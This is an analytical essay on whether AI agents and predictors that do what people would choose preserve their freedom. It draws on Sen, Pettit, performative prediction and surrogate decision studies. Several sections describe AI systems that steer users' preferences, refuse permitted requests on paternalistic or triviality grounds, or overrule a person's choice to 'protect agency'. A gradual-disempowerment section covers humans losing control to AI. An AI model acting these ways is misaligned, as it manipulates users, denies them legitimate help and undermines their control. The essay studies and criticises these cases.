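The doctors of an unconscious man who cannot swallow ask whether he would have chosen a feeding tube. Taken literally, the question has the absurd answer that he would refuse it, because he would have to be awake to choose, and if he were awake he could eat. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it when it explains an actual fact by what would happen under some condition, and gets the fact wrong because the condition would change other things.

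Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, illustrates the fallacy with two examples. Susan Wolf describes someone who meets an attacker in a dark street and is too frightened to scream. Terror stops the victim from even choosing to scream, yet she would count as able to scream if being able to do something meant that one would succeed if one chose to. Gary Watson describes a squash player, whom Southwood calls Alma, who is such a bad loser that she cannot shake hands with an opponent who has beaten her without punching him in the face. A fully rational Alma would want to shake hands, but the actual Alma should go away and cool off.

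Michael Smith's remedy is to treat the rational Alma as an adviser and ask what she would want the actual Alma to do, given that the actual Alma throws punches. The same change fixes the question about the feeding tube. The doctors should ask what the man, while awake, wanted to happen if he ever became unable to swallow. Pettit's point that a preference covers each possible case leads to the same answer, because the doctors should apply the man's preference for the case in which he is unconscious.

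Southwood warns that this sort of remedy can concede too much. Suppose rich people ought to give away a certain share of their income, but hardly any of them will. If their duties depended on rules they would agree to for people as they actually are, they might agree to a smaller share, and their selfishness would have reduced their duty. Southwood calls this the concessional fallacy, and replies that people who won't give now might give if they had agreed to. The worry matters less for Sen, because freedom includes the freedom to act on one's faults. Someone who decides for a selfish man therefore has to allow for his selfishness, even though selfishness should not reduce a duty.

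The act of choosing can also change what an awake person does. In a 1997 essay, Sen imagined a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but who would not take it if he had to pick a chair himself. A host who gave him a hard chair because he would have chosen it would follow the counterfactual choice exactly but fail to give the guest what he wanted. Similarly, a woman who loves surprise parties cannot arrange one for herself. Both examples count only against the wording of Sen's test. They support his broader thought, because other people's decisions give the guest and the woman something they could not have got by choosing. The host needs to know what the guest would like him to do, which can differ from what the guest would choose for himself. With that correction, the conditional fallacy leaves Sen's claim almost intact.

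### Acts that count only if they are one's own

A man has quarrelled with his sister. That night, while he is asleep, his AI agent predicts word for word the apology he would write the next morning and sends it to her. She now knows what he would have said, but he has not apologised to her. An apology or a vow has value partly because the person makes it, so an agent that does exactly what the person would have chosen can still leave out part of that value.

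Southwood makes the related point that a wiser version of a person could encourage him to follow a principle, or punish him for breaking it, but only he can decide to live by it. In a footnote, Southwood considers an exception for people who have authorised others to decide for them. Some legal systems, for instance, let a stand-in speak the words at a wedding, but only after the absent partner has agreed to marry. The man could likewise have approved the apology before his agent sent it. The authority would then have come from his own act, so he would have had freedom as control but exercised it earlier.

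People may also want to decide for themselves in matters that someone else could handle well. A woman who enjoys planning trips may prefer choosing Lisbon herself to choosing Oslo herself, and prefer either to having someone else choose Lisbon for her. An agent that chooses and books her holiday cannot give her what she most wants, even if it correctly predicts that she would go to Lisbon. For the same reason, a patient may object to any tool that predicts his wishes, whatever it predicts.

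Sen can accept this, because his comprehensive outcomes already include how a result comes about. A decider who follows the woman's preferences over such outcomes will hand the choice back, so her effective freedom will require control. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), an April paper that shares its main title with the one on superposition, gives a reason to think this reply is incomplete. It grants that autonomy can be one more thing people want, as long as their preferences are stable, informed and unmanipulated. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form their preferences and delegate decisions. A woman who had never planned anything for herself might attach no value to planning, and a decider who followed that preference faithfully would leave her as she was.

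People's wishes about who does something can affect what they get out of it, even when they have no control over who does it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a person. They then randomly assigned each participant a partner, told them which kind it was, and had the two exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Participants rated the AI's support above human support only if they had chosen an AI. Because the assignment was random, their choices had no effect on which partner they got. The experiments therefore show that getting the kind of partner they chose affects how people rate the help, but not what making the decision themselves would add.

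Sen's claim fails for apologies and vows, because no decision by another person can have the same value. For holidays, a version of the claim survives. Under that version, the decider has nothing to do if the woman would like to plan the trip herself, but a good deal to do if she would rather not.

### Deciders who shape the preferences they predict

Acting on a prediction can change the thing predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their opening example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They add that recommendations shape preferences in a similar way.

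The idea is much older in economics. In a later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy by theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change what it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast can be published and still come true exactly. The forecaster would then be right partly because the forecast influenced the outcome.

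Engineers usually fit a model to data that stay the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data people generate once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), so it measures how well the model predicts people it has already affected. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives the same θ.

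A stable model need not have the smallest error, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and that each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The stable prediction is 63.3%, because the coin then lands heads 63.3% of the time. But the model's average squared error is slightly smaller if it predicts 70% (0.230 against 0.232), even though that prediction is false and the chance of heads rises only to 65%. The error is smaller because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

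Suppose a listener, left to herself, would choose jazz on 60 evenings out of 100 and folk on the other 40. A music system picks for her and always plays the genre she is more likely to want, so it plays jazz every night and matches her choice 60% of the time. After some months of this, she would choose jazz on 75 evenings out of 100. The system now matches her choice 75% of the time, but only because she wants folk less often. It is no more responsive to her, since it still plays jazz on every evening when she wants folk.

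A second system doesn't change her tastes. It tries to predict her mood, and it is right on 70% of the evenings when she wants jazz and 70% of the evenings when she wants folk. At first it is more accurate than the jazz-only system, which is right 60% of the time. A few months later, the jazz-only system is right 75% of the time. A company that compared the two by accuracy would then keep the jazz-only system, which plays jazz whatever she wants that evening.

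Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's error into its error on a person's original tastes and the change in error that comes from changing those tastes. They call success on the first part "learning" and success on the second "steering." The jazz-only system has an error of 40% on the listener's original tastes, and the change in her tastes lowers this by 15 points, to 25%. Retraining will not expose the steering, because a model fitted to her new habits will also play jazz every night. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. If months of folk would have raised her taste for folk from 40% to 55%, a system that always played folk would have been stable too, and what she "would have chosen" would depend on what the system happened to play first.

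The jazz-only system fails Pettit's test of content-independence because it wouldn't play folk even if she preferred it. A subtler system could pass by playing jazz until her tastes had shifted, then playing whatever she wanted under a contract that nobody could revoke. Her preference would then decide what played, whatever she preferred and however anyone felt about her. Pettit's conditions concern how a preference determines the outcome, but this system shaped the preference itself. Pettit observes that the standard view of liberty counts manipulation of the will as interference, but his own conditions for a decisive preference don't rule it out.

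A system can end up steering people without anyone planning it if its training rewards the result. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if a system had turned him into a believer. He values the first showing of such material at −100 and, once he is a believer, values each later showing at +100. After three rounds the total is 100, so a system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. Tying the system to his first recorded preferences doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob was already a believer when engineers recorded them, the system would keep reinforcing his belief. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such training goals and find that every one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

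Experiments with real people offer some evidence of such shifts. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had chosen a human and been given the AI instead. They may simply have learned that the AI was better than they expected, which would be an ordinary reason to change their minds. But if a decider overrules people's choices and they are more willing to agree afterwards, that doesn't prove the first decision followed their wishes.

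A recommender can also treat a passing change in behaviour as a lasting preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that this lasting effect came more from a change in what the system showed people than from a direct change in the people themselves.

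Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers the best reply to these worries. Hardt assumes that part of what people do is independent of the model. The average outcome is αf\* + βh, where f\* is the independent part, h is the model's prediction, and α and β give the strength of each. In Hardt's example, f\* is a video's quality and the outcome is how long people watch it. The platform displays videos with high predictions prominently, so people watch them longer. Suppose a video's quality alone is worth 10 minutes, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. A first prediction of zero gives 10 minutes of watching. Engineers then retrain the model to predict 10, which gives 15 minutes. Predicting 15 gives 17.5, and with further retraining the figures approach 20. The platform has doubled the watching time for every video, so the ranking still reflects quality. Since each step is half the size of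 the one before, the engineers can also work out β and subtract the platform's influence. If β is 1 or more, the figures never settle on their own, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes them settle and keeps the ranking right.

If the listener's taste works like this, engineers could in principle recover what she liked before the system began. But the proof holds only if there is an independent part, and in a case like the doctor's two job offers there may be none. The influence must also be fairly uniform. Hardt shows that when it differs from item to item, the stable predictions can lose the original ranking, and that when it changes over time, two rounds of retraining are no longer enough to recover her original taste. A company that profits from the shift in her taste also has little reason to undo it.

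Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers a possible economy in which AI can do a large share of the mental work that people now do for pay. Ruan argues that people's purchases and clicks would be weak evidence there of what is good for them, because the systems that serve their wants would also help to produce them. Drawing on Sen's idea of capability, the essay instead defines value as a lasting contribution to what people and communities are able to do and be. The more a system can shape preferences, the more Ruan requires before satisfying them counts as a benefit: people must be able to endorse the preference on reflection, contest the system's influence and reverse it, and someone must measure their well-being independently. The argument is conceptual and offers no data. Endorsement alone would not be enough, since Begon's hypnotist could produce that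 too. Being able to reverse the influence is a better safeguard, because it doesn't rely on the judgement that the system may have altered.

Ruan also warns that an AI delegate might follow a person's stated aim faithfully while gradually reducing the person's capacity to revise it. Hardt's method could miss this, because the aim would hardly ever change and so would look like a stable signal.

According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), AI systems will shape people's preferences more strongly as the systems become more capable, personalised and widespread. This shaping does not always take freedom away. A listener who asks for months of jazz because she wants to learn to like it has chosen the influence. Sen's claim applies to her, but not to a listener whose system changed her taste without her knowledge, even if it then plays exactly what she would choose.

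## What changes when the decider is an AI

Suppose an AI chooses between two options, A and B, for each of 100 people. Their preferences are settled, and nobody has tampered with them. Eighty want A and 20 want B. If the AI gives everyone A, 80 people get what they want. If it instead uses a predictor that is right three times in four for both groups, 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 get what they want, for a total of 75. A company that chose the more accurate rule would therefore give everyone A, and the people who want B would never get it.

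### Accuracy and tracking

The 80 people who get A under the rule are in the same position as the man whose noisy neighbour moved away. If any of them had wanted B, they would have got A anyway. On Pettit's account, the rule therefore leaves none of the 100 free in the matter, although it satisfies most of them.

One way to measure the difference is by how much more likely people are to get A if they want it than if they want B. Under the rule, they are no more likely to get it, because everyone gets A. With the predictor, they are 50 percentage points more likely, because A goes to 75% of the people who want it and 25% of the people who want B.

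This responsiveness leads to more mistakes overall. The predictor gives B to 35 people. Fifteen of them want B and do better than under the rule, but the other 20 want A and do worse. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule does less harm. The predictor does less harm only if denying B to someone who wants it is more than a third worse than denying A to someone who wants it. That might be so if A is a meal with pork and the people who want B have a religious objection to pork.

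Accuracy is also a poor sign that an AI has taken over people's decisions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose a "Turing-like test" for agency, in which an AI tries to predict what people will choose. They suggest that an AI could be said to pre-empt human agency if its accuracy exceeds some threshold, such as 30%. The rule that gives everyone A would exceed that threshold with 80% accuracy, although it uses no information about anybody. Even a perfect predictor can leave the decision to the person, as when a wife always knows what her husband will order in a restaurant but he orders for himself.

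### If one person changed her mind

Even the difference of 50 points doesn't show that the predictor follows any one person's preference. Suppose that 35 of the 100 people belong to a certain religion, and that 15 of them want B, compared with only 5 of the other 65. A program that gives B to every member and A to everyone else would get the same results as the predictor, because it would be right for 15 of the 20 people who want B and 60 of the 80 who want A.

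Suppose one member who wanted B changes her mind, and nothing else about her changes. She still belongs to the religion, so the program still gives her B. Any predictor that used only age, sex and religion would do the same, however accurate it was. Her preference tends to go with the facts that determine what she gets, but it has no effect itself.

A harder test than accuracy is therefore whether the output would change if one person alone changed her mind. A system can pass only if evidence of that change reaches it and its output depends on that evidence. Facts about her group would stay the same, but what she says and does may change, so a system that uses her own words has a better chance of passing.

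Personal data can still be out of date. Suppose an agent repeats whatever each person chose last year, and 10 people out of 100 have since changed their minds. The agent is 90% accurate overall but wrong for everyone who changed their mind. Like the sister who relies on what her brother told her last year, it follows people's preferences but misses any change since then. Overall accuracy hides this fault when few people change their minds, so an evaluator could look for it by scoring the agent separately on those who did.

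### Wishes that the maker dislikes

Content-independence requires that a person get whichever option she prefers. This condition is harder to meet when the AI's maker favors some options over others. For example, a woman might ask her agent to book a flight with an airline that pays the maker no commission, to order cigarettes, and to send threatening messages to her former husband.

The maker can justify a refusal to send the messages because it protects her former husband. The refusal also doesn't restrict the kind of liberty that Sen's theorem describes, which makes people decisive only over their own personal sphere, because whether he lives in fear is outside hers. The maker can't justify booking a different airline in the same way, since the only interest at stake besides hers is the maker's own.

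Refusing to order the cigarettes would be paternalism, which Begon defines as interfering with people's autonomous choices because one distrusts their judgement about their own interests and thinks one's own is better. But she counts a choice only if the person makes it without coercion, in a clear emotional state and after careful thought, knows the relevant facts, and doesn't rely on mistaken reasoning. An agent could respect these standards by telling the woman something she didn't know, or by asking her again the next morning. The agent's maker could also abuse them, because hardly anybody thinks carefully before buying a packet of cigarettes.

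Harm to others can also excuse too many refusals. A cheap flight adds to pollution, and an honest bad review costs a restaurant money. If the maker counted every such effect, its agent could refuse almost anything. It would be more reasonable for the agent to refuse only what a conscientious human secretary would refuse. But when a secretary refuses, her employer can ask somebody else. If most people's agents ran on a few companies' models, one company's rule could prevent millions of people from having the same thing done.

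An AI might also refuse a request because it seems trivial. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) set out what an AI system must do to give people real assistance. They reject an earlier definition of assistance partly because a system could meet it by serving trivial goals that have little to do with a person's well-being. This is sensible advice for people deciding what to build, and they say they don't intend engineers to automate their criteria. If engineers did, somebody other than the user would have to decide which of the user's wishes mattered. Refusing even a trivial wish can limit a person's freedom, as Torvald's ban on macaroons limited Nora's.

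### Who can change the machine

If machines replaced the disabled woman's servants in Sen's example, as Begon suggests, she would seem more secure, because a machine has no moods and she would never have to flatter it. In Pettit's terms, the decider's attitude could no longer affect the outcome, because a machine has none.

However, the company that provides the machine may still have power over her. Unlike the maker of a stairlift she has bought, a company that runs an AI agent on its own computers can alter what the agent does, raise its price or withdraw it. Favour-independence fails whenever somebody could take the service away at will, even if they mean her no harm. Although she pays for the service, she is in much the same position as the potentate's subjects if nothing restrains the company.

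She may even be less secure than with volunteers, because one update can change every copy of an agent at once, whereas twenty volunteers are unlikely to leave on the same day. She would be more secure if a contract fixed the price and required a year's notice before the service ended, or if rival companies offered agents that could take over within a day. She could also run the model on her own computer so that no company could withdraw it, although she would still need somebody for repairs.

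### What virtual control of an AI requires

The woman whose agent books her holidays has virtual control only if she could step in as effectively as the householder can when her gardener displeases her.

She must be able to see what the agent did, including any messages it sent. She also needs some idea of what it rejected. If the agent books a dull hotel because it never considered a better one, she can't detect the mistake from the booking alone.

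She must also understand what she sees well enough to tell whether it suits her. She doesn't need to know how the model works, just as the householder doesn't need to know botany. But she can't rely on feeling in control. Mitelut and colleagues review experiments in which people felt that they had caused events when they hadn't, in some cases because the events matched their predictions. An agent that regularly does what she expects might give her the same feeling, even if she couldn't stop it.

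If she dislikes what the agent did, she must be able to reverse it, as she can by cancelling a refundable booking. The agent should therefore ask her before it does anything she could not undo, such as sending a friend a cruel message.

Finally, she must be able to leave. Besides closing her account, she needs to be able to take her records to another provider or plan the holiday herself, which may be difficult if she hasn't planned one for ten years.

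A user can have virtual control over an AI agent without checking everything it does. Suppose the agent makes 200 small decisions a day and each takes half a minute to check. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, but checking ten at random would take five. If two of each day's 200 decisions go against her wishes, she has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them on a given day, and about a 95% chance over a month. This is good enough for catching a recurring fault, such as always buying the more expensive brand, but it gives little protection against a single serious mistake.

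With these abilities, the woman can keep her preference in control even if the agent predicts badly. An agent that guessed from her age and religion would fail the change-of-mind test by itself. But if she changed her mind, she would see the wrong booking and correct it, so she and the agent together would pass. The provider must not be able to remove these controls at will. If it could remove the cancel button in the next update, she would have control only for as long as the provider allowed it.

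### The case for letting an AI decide

Officials who plan a malaria campaign have to go by what nearly everyone wants. A travel agent can attend to an individual, but only for a few minutes, and knows only what the customer mentions. An AI agent planning a woman's trip with access to her messages could take into account that she sleeps badly in cities and wants to see her aunt. It could do this for millions of people, with a different result for each. Where one person's outcome doesn't have to affect anyone else's, nobody has to be in the position of the villager who disagrees with the majority.

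Such help could also increase what people are able to do. In London and Heidari's model, which builds on Sen's, people turn resources into functionings, and how well they can do this depends on their own characteristics and their society. Strong legs, for instance, make a two-storey house safe to live in. Freedom in this model corresponds to Sen's capability, and an AI system is one more resource for increasing it. If an old man can no longer carry his shopping, an assistant that orders groceries may restore options he had lost.

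A person's capability includes only what he can reach by choosing. If an AI assistant decided everything he ate and he couldn't redirect it, he would have a full fridge but would not be freer in what he ate. The model describes what AI help would have to achieve, not how often real systems achieve it.

Someone who could do his own shopping may also gain. If an assistant saves him two hours a week, he can spend them on choices that matter more to him, such as where his children go to school. Sen argued that nobody can control everything in a complex society, and nobody can attend to everything in their own life either. The rich have long employed secretaries and servants to help with this, and a cheap AI agent could do the same for people who could never afford them. Somebody who hands over the small decisions to keep the large ones has exercised freedom as control. He loses part of the benefit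 if he has to supervise the agent closely, so it matters whether checking takes five minutes or 100.

### Systems that do what people intend

AI safety researchers often aim to build intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what people intend. But Mitelut and colleagues argue that powerful systems of this kind will tend to reduce people's agency. By agency they mean, roughly, having many worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. They take this definition from Pettit and note that it broadly agrees with Sen's idea of capability.

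Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that people's intentions depend on their surroundings, including any AI they use. If a system succeeds whenever people approve of what it does, it can do better either by solving harder problems or by making people easier to please, and the second will often be simpler. People may not object, because they can lose control while still feeling in control. By this argument, a system could narrow people's goals without misunderstanding what they want, lying to them or seeking power for itself.

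They illustrate this with simulations of a person who chooses repeatedly among four options with the same average reward. In one simulation, the value of each option to the person drifts at random over 10,000 steps, and the person keeps using all four. In another, an AI recommends whichever option it estimates to be most valuable, and the recommendation slightly raises that option's value to the person. The AI's influence is only 1/200 as large as the random influence, but one option gradually displaces the other three.

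The result is less surprising than it looks, because random pushes mostly cancel out, whereas the AI keeps pushing up whichever option is ahead. For example, 10,000 pushes of size 1 in random directions typically add up to about 100, while 10,000 pushes of size 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. Mitelut and colleagues also tried an AI that used only the person's original values, which slowed the loss of options but did not prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could change an option's value did preserve the options, though they call this result trivial.

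The simulations assume that recommendations change what people value, so they don't show how much real recommendations do so. The simulated person also probably doesn't lose options in the ordinary sense, because she would still get any of the four if she chose it. Her preference has changed, as in the case of the listener's shift towards jazz, and whether she is less free depends on whether she accepted the influence knowingly.

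Mitelut and colleagues want designers to make preserving agency a separate goal, alongside doing what people ask. They measure agency by adding up the values of a person's goals, where each value also reflects how able the person is to achieve that goal. To stop a large gain in one goal from offsetting the loss of another, they multiply the value of any goal that has got worse by a penalty factor. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12 and reduce the other to zero. The sum rises from 10 to 12, and the penalty makes no difference because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. The formula therefore fails when a goal is lost completely, which is when it matters most. Subtracting a penalty for the size of the loss would avoid this.

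Any rule that protects options may also conflict with what people want, because people sometimes choose to give options up, as in Begon's example of sterilisation. An AI that penalised all lost options would resist such decisions. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge what preserves agency, so an AI could try to protect a woman's freedom by overruling her decision to be sterilised. They reduce this danger somewhat by suggesting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point, since an AI that protected only those rights would not interfere with most personal commitments.

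### A welfare theorem that includes autonomy

Economists have a result about when people's separate choices in a market work out well for everybody. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome if everything that matters has a price. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The theorem takes for granted that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare counts. When an agent shops for a woman, the two come apart. *Post-AGI Economies*, the April 2026 paper on autonomy as a condition of forming preferences, restates the theorem for such an economy. It makes seven assumptions, which in plain terms are these:

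- There is a settled answer, before trading starts, to whose welfare counts. Human beings always count, while an AI may be a tool, a delegate that acts for somebody, or something whose own welfare counts.
- Every right that affects someone's welfare has a price, or else the rules assign or protect it.
- A delegate aims at the welfare of the person it acts for, or the person's costs include a charge that brings its choices back into line with hers.
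- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or facing regulation.
- Buyers can verify the origin, quality and alignment of what they buy and know who is liable for it, and prices reflect all this.
- Everyone takes prices as given, and everyone whose welfare counts buys what is best for them within their budget.
- Welfare changes without sudden jumps, and some small change in what a person has could always make them better off.

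If all seven hold, the market outcome is efficient even when rights count as well as goods, meaning that no arrangement possible under the same institutions would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The classical proof starts by supposing that such an arrangement existed. The person who gains could not have afforded their share, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now, because otherwise they could have spent the difference on something better. The arrangement would therefore cost more in total than the market outcome. But the economy cannot produce anything worth more than the market outcome at those prices, so the arrangement is impossible.

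The paper also gives an upper limit on how much a person can lose when a delegate's aims are slightly wrong. Suppose a week in Lisbon is worth 10 to a woman and a week in Oslo is worth 8, but her agent scores them 9 and 9.5. It books Oslo, so she loses 2. The agent undervalued Lisbon by 1 and overvalued Oslo by 1.5. Her loss cannot exceed the sum of those errors, 2.5. If agents pass the task to other agents, each can add a further error.

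This is reassuring about small errors, provided that one can measure both sets of values on the same scale. The theorem is less reassuring because it assumes most of what is in dispute. The music system that changed a listener's taste without her knowledge would violate the assumption about manipulation. The assumption about delegates requires an agent to choose something the woman would have chosen, which is close to Sen's effective freedom. An agent could meet this requirement while she controlled nothing, unless control was one of the rights her welfare depended on.

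When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market will succeed, though it still may. The paper suggests restoring the guarantee through liability, audits and disclosure of what an agent aims at. One could object that economists have long known about unreliable delegates and hidden information. The paper acknowledges this but argues that AI makes these problems more common and larger in scale.

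### Losing control together

The theorem compares outcomes under fixed institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with AI changing the institutions themselves. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to function. A government that needs its people's work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy even if it doesn't care about them.

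As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions need people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this weakens both kinds of influence, and that losses in one area can lead to losses in another. For instance, people who lose economic power may find it harder to influence politics. Humans could permanently lose control, even without a sudden takeover and even if each AI does what its user wants.

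This matters for the part of Sen's claim about public action. Pettit could say that a woman's preference helped control the police because citizens could force the government to change course. If the government no longer needed them, they might lose that power, and safe streets would depend on the government's goodwill. Her own agent might still satisfy every condition when it booked her holidays, but an agent that serves one person cannot give her a say in whether her region has malaria.

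Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such accounts leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but none that would slow it down. People organise and fight back, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. When customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

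Jedlička concludes that events are unlikely to unfold as these accounts describe, and that more futures are possible than they allow. The reply is persuasive against the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without a struggle, but it doesn't show that they would win. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, because a strike can stop a factory only while the factory needs its workers. Jedlička expects some resistance before or during the spread of AI, when people would still have that power. But Jedlička also lists attachment among the forces that will shape how people respond, and people who have grown attached to an AI that serves them well may see no reason to resist it.

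## Studies of decisions made for patients who cannot choose

Doctors regularly decide for someone who, like Sen's patient, cannot say what he wants. The bioethicist Brian Earp and his colleagues open *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with the case of a 26-year-old woman they call S. Her heart stops and doctors revive her, but lack of oxygen has damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions. The doctors ask her family whether to continue the treatment, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

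If S had written an advance directive listing the treatments she would refuse, the doctors could have followed it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) explains the two main standards for deciding on a patient's behalf without one. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker chooses what the patient would have chosen if she were able to decide. Under the best-interests standard, the decision-maker chooses the option that would do most for her overall well-being, taking her wishes into account. Most American states tell relatives to use substituted judgment, while the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decision-makers in England and Wales to act in the patient's best interests.

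A patient who writes an advance directive exercises freedom as control, because he makes the choice himself ahead of time. Under the best-interests standard, the decider may go against what the patient would have chosen. Substituted judgment is the real practice closest to Sen's example, because the patient chooses nothing but the decision is supposed to be the one he would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a "counterfactual question" about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the decider ought to follow the answer. Research can measure how often people answer the counterfactual question correctly. If they usually get it wrong, substituted judgment rarely gives patients effective freedom, even if Sen is right about what that freedom is.

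### How well relatives predict

A surrogate is the person who decides for the patient, usually a close relative. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their review from the year before, which pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. In each study, researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in situations where they could no longer decide, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and recovery is unlikely, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

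The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's 95% confidence interval as 63% to 72%. It also reports that the review found 79% accuracy for questions about the patient's present health and 58% for questions about dementia.

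*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in claiming that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Random guessing between two possible answers is right half the time, and the whole confidence interval for surrogates' accuracy lies above that. But chance is an easy standard to beat. If most patients would refuse a certain treatment, always guessing "refuse" would also be right more than half the time.

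In the review, surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate at predicting the patients' wishes than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy, but most of the discussions were single, informal conversations, so longer or repeated ones might still help. However, according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, neither choosing the surrogate nor talking beforehand seems to raise accuracy much. Talking does make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collects accuracy figures from studies of dementia and reports their spread, without pooling them into a new average.

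The finding about conversations matters for Sen's claim because, on Pettit's account, the patient gets effective freedom only if his wish brings about the decision. The most obvious way for him to make that happen is to tell his surrogate what he wants. If surrogates who have heard a patient's wishes predict no better than those who haven't, then telling them has little effect on average, though some surrogates may still listen well.

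Surrogates may instead be consulting their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves. This can be a sensible way to guess. If husbands and wives gave the same answer 70% of the time, a husband who reported his own wish would be right that often. But his answer would not depend on what his wife wanted, just as the meal does not depend on what the man wants when his sister cooks what she herself likes.

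### What hypothetical scenarios cannot show

These studies compare a surrogate's prediction with what the patient said while well. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find out what treatment patients want while they are incapacitated. The patient's earlier answer is a substitute, and it may be a poor one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. A surrogate who remembered every earlier answer would score 100% in a study but be wrong in hospital about the patients who had changed their minds.

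Shalowitz and colleagues also suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, because they are frightened or grieving and may struggle with the medical facts. That seems likely, though real surrogates also have advantages, such as being able to question the doctors and compare memories with the rest of the family. People given a scenario on paper may read only that recovery is "unlikely", which one person may take to mean a one in five chance and another one in a thousand.

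A surrogate may not follow even a correct prediction of what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients who could not choose. Five said they would not use a tool for predicting patients' wishes, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

Checking decisions against what real patients say afterwards would be better, but Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why this is hard. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask him whether that was the right decision, so the check would miss the mistakes that doctors would most want to know about. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants, so his answer may differ from the one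 he would have given before.

### Predicting from other patients, or from the patient's own words

Because relatives are so often wrong about what patients want, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as accurately. They based the rule on surveys of the American public. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. When a scenario gave no numbers, they relied on whether it described the outlook positively or negatively.

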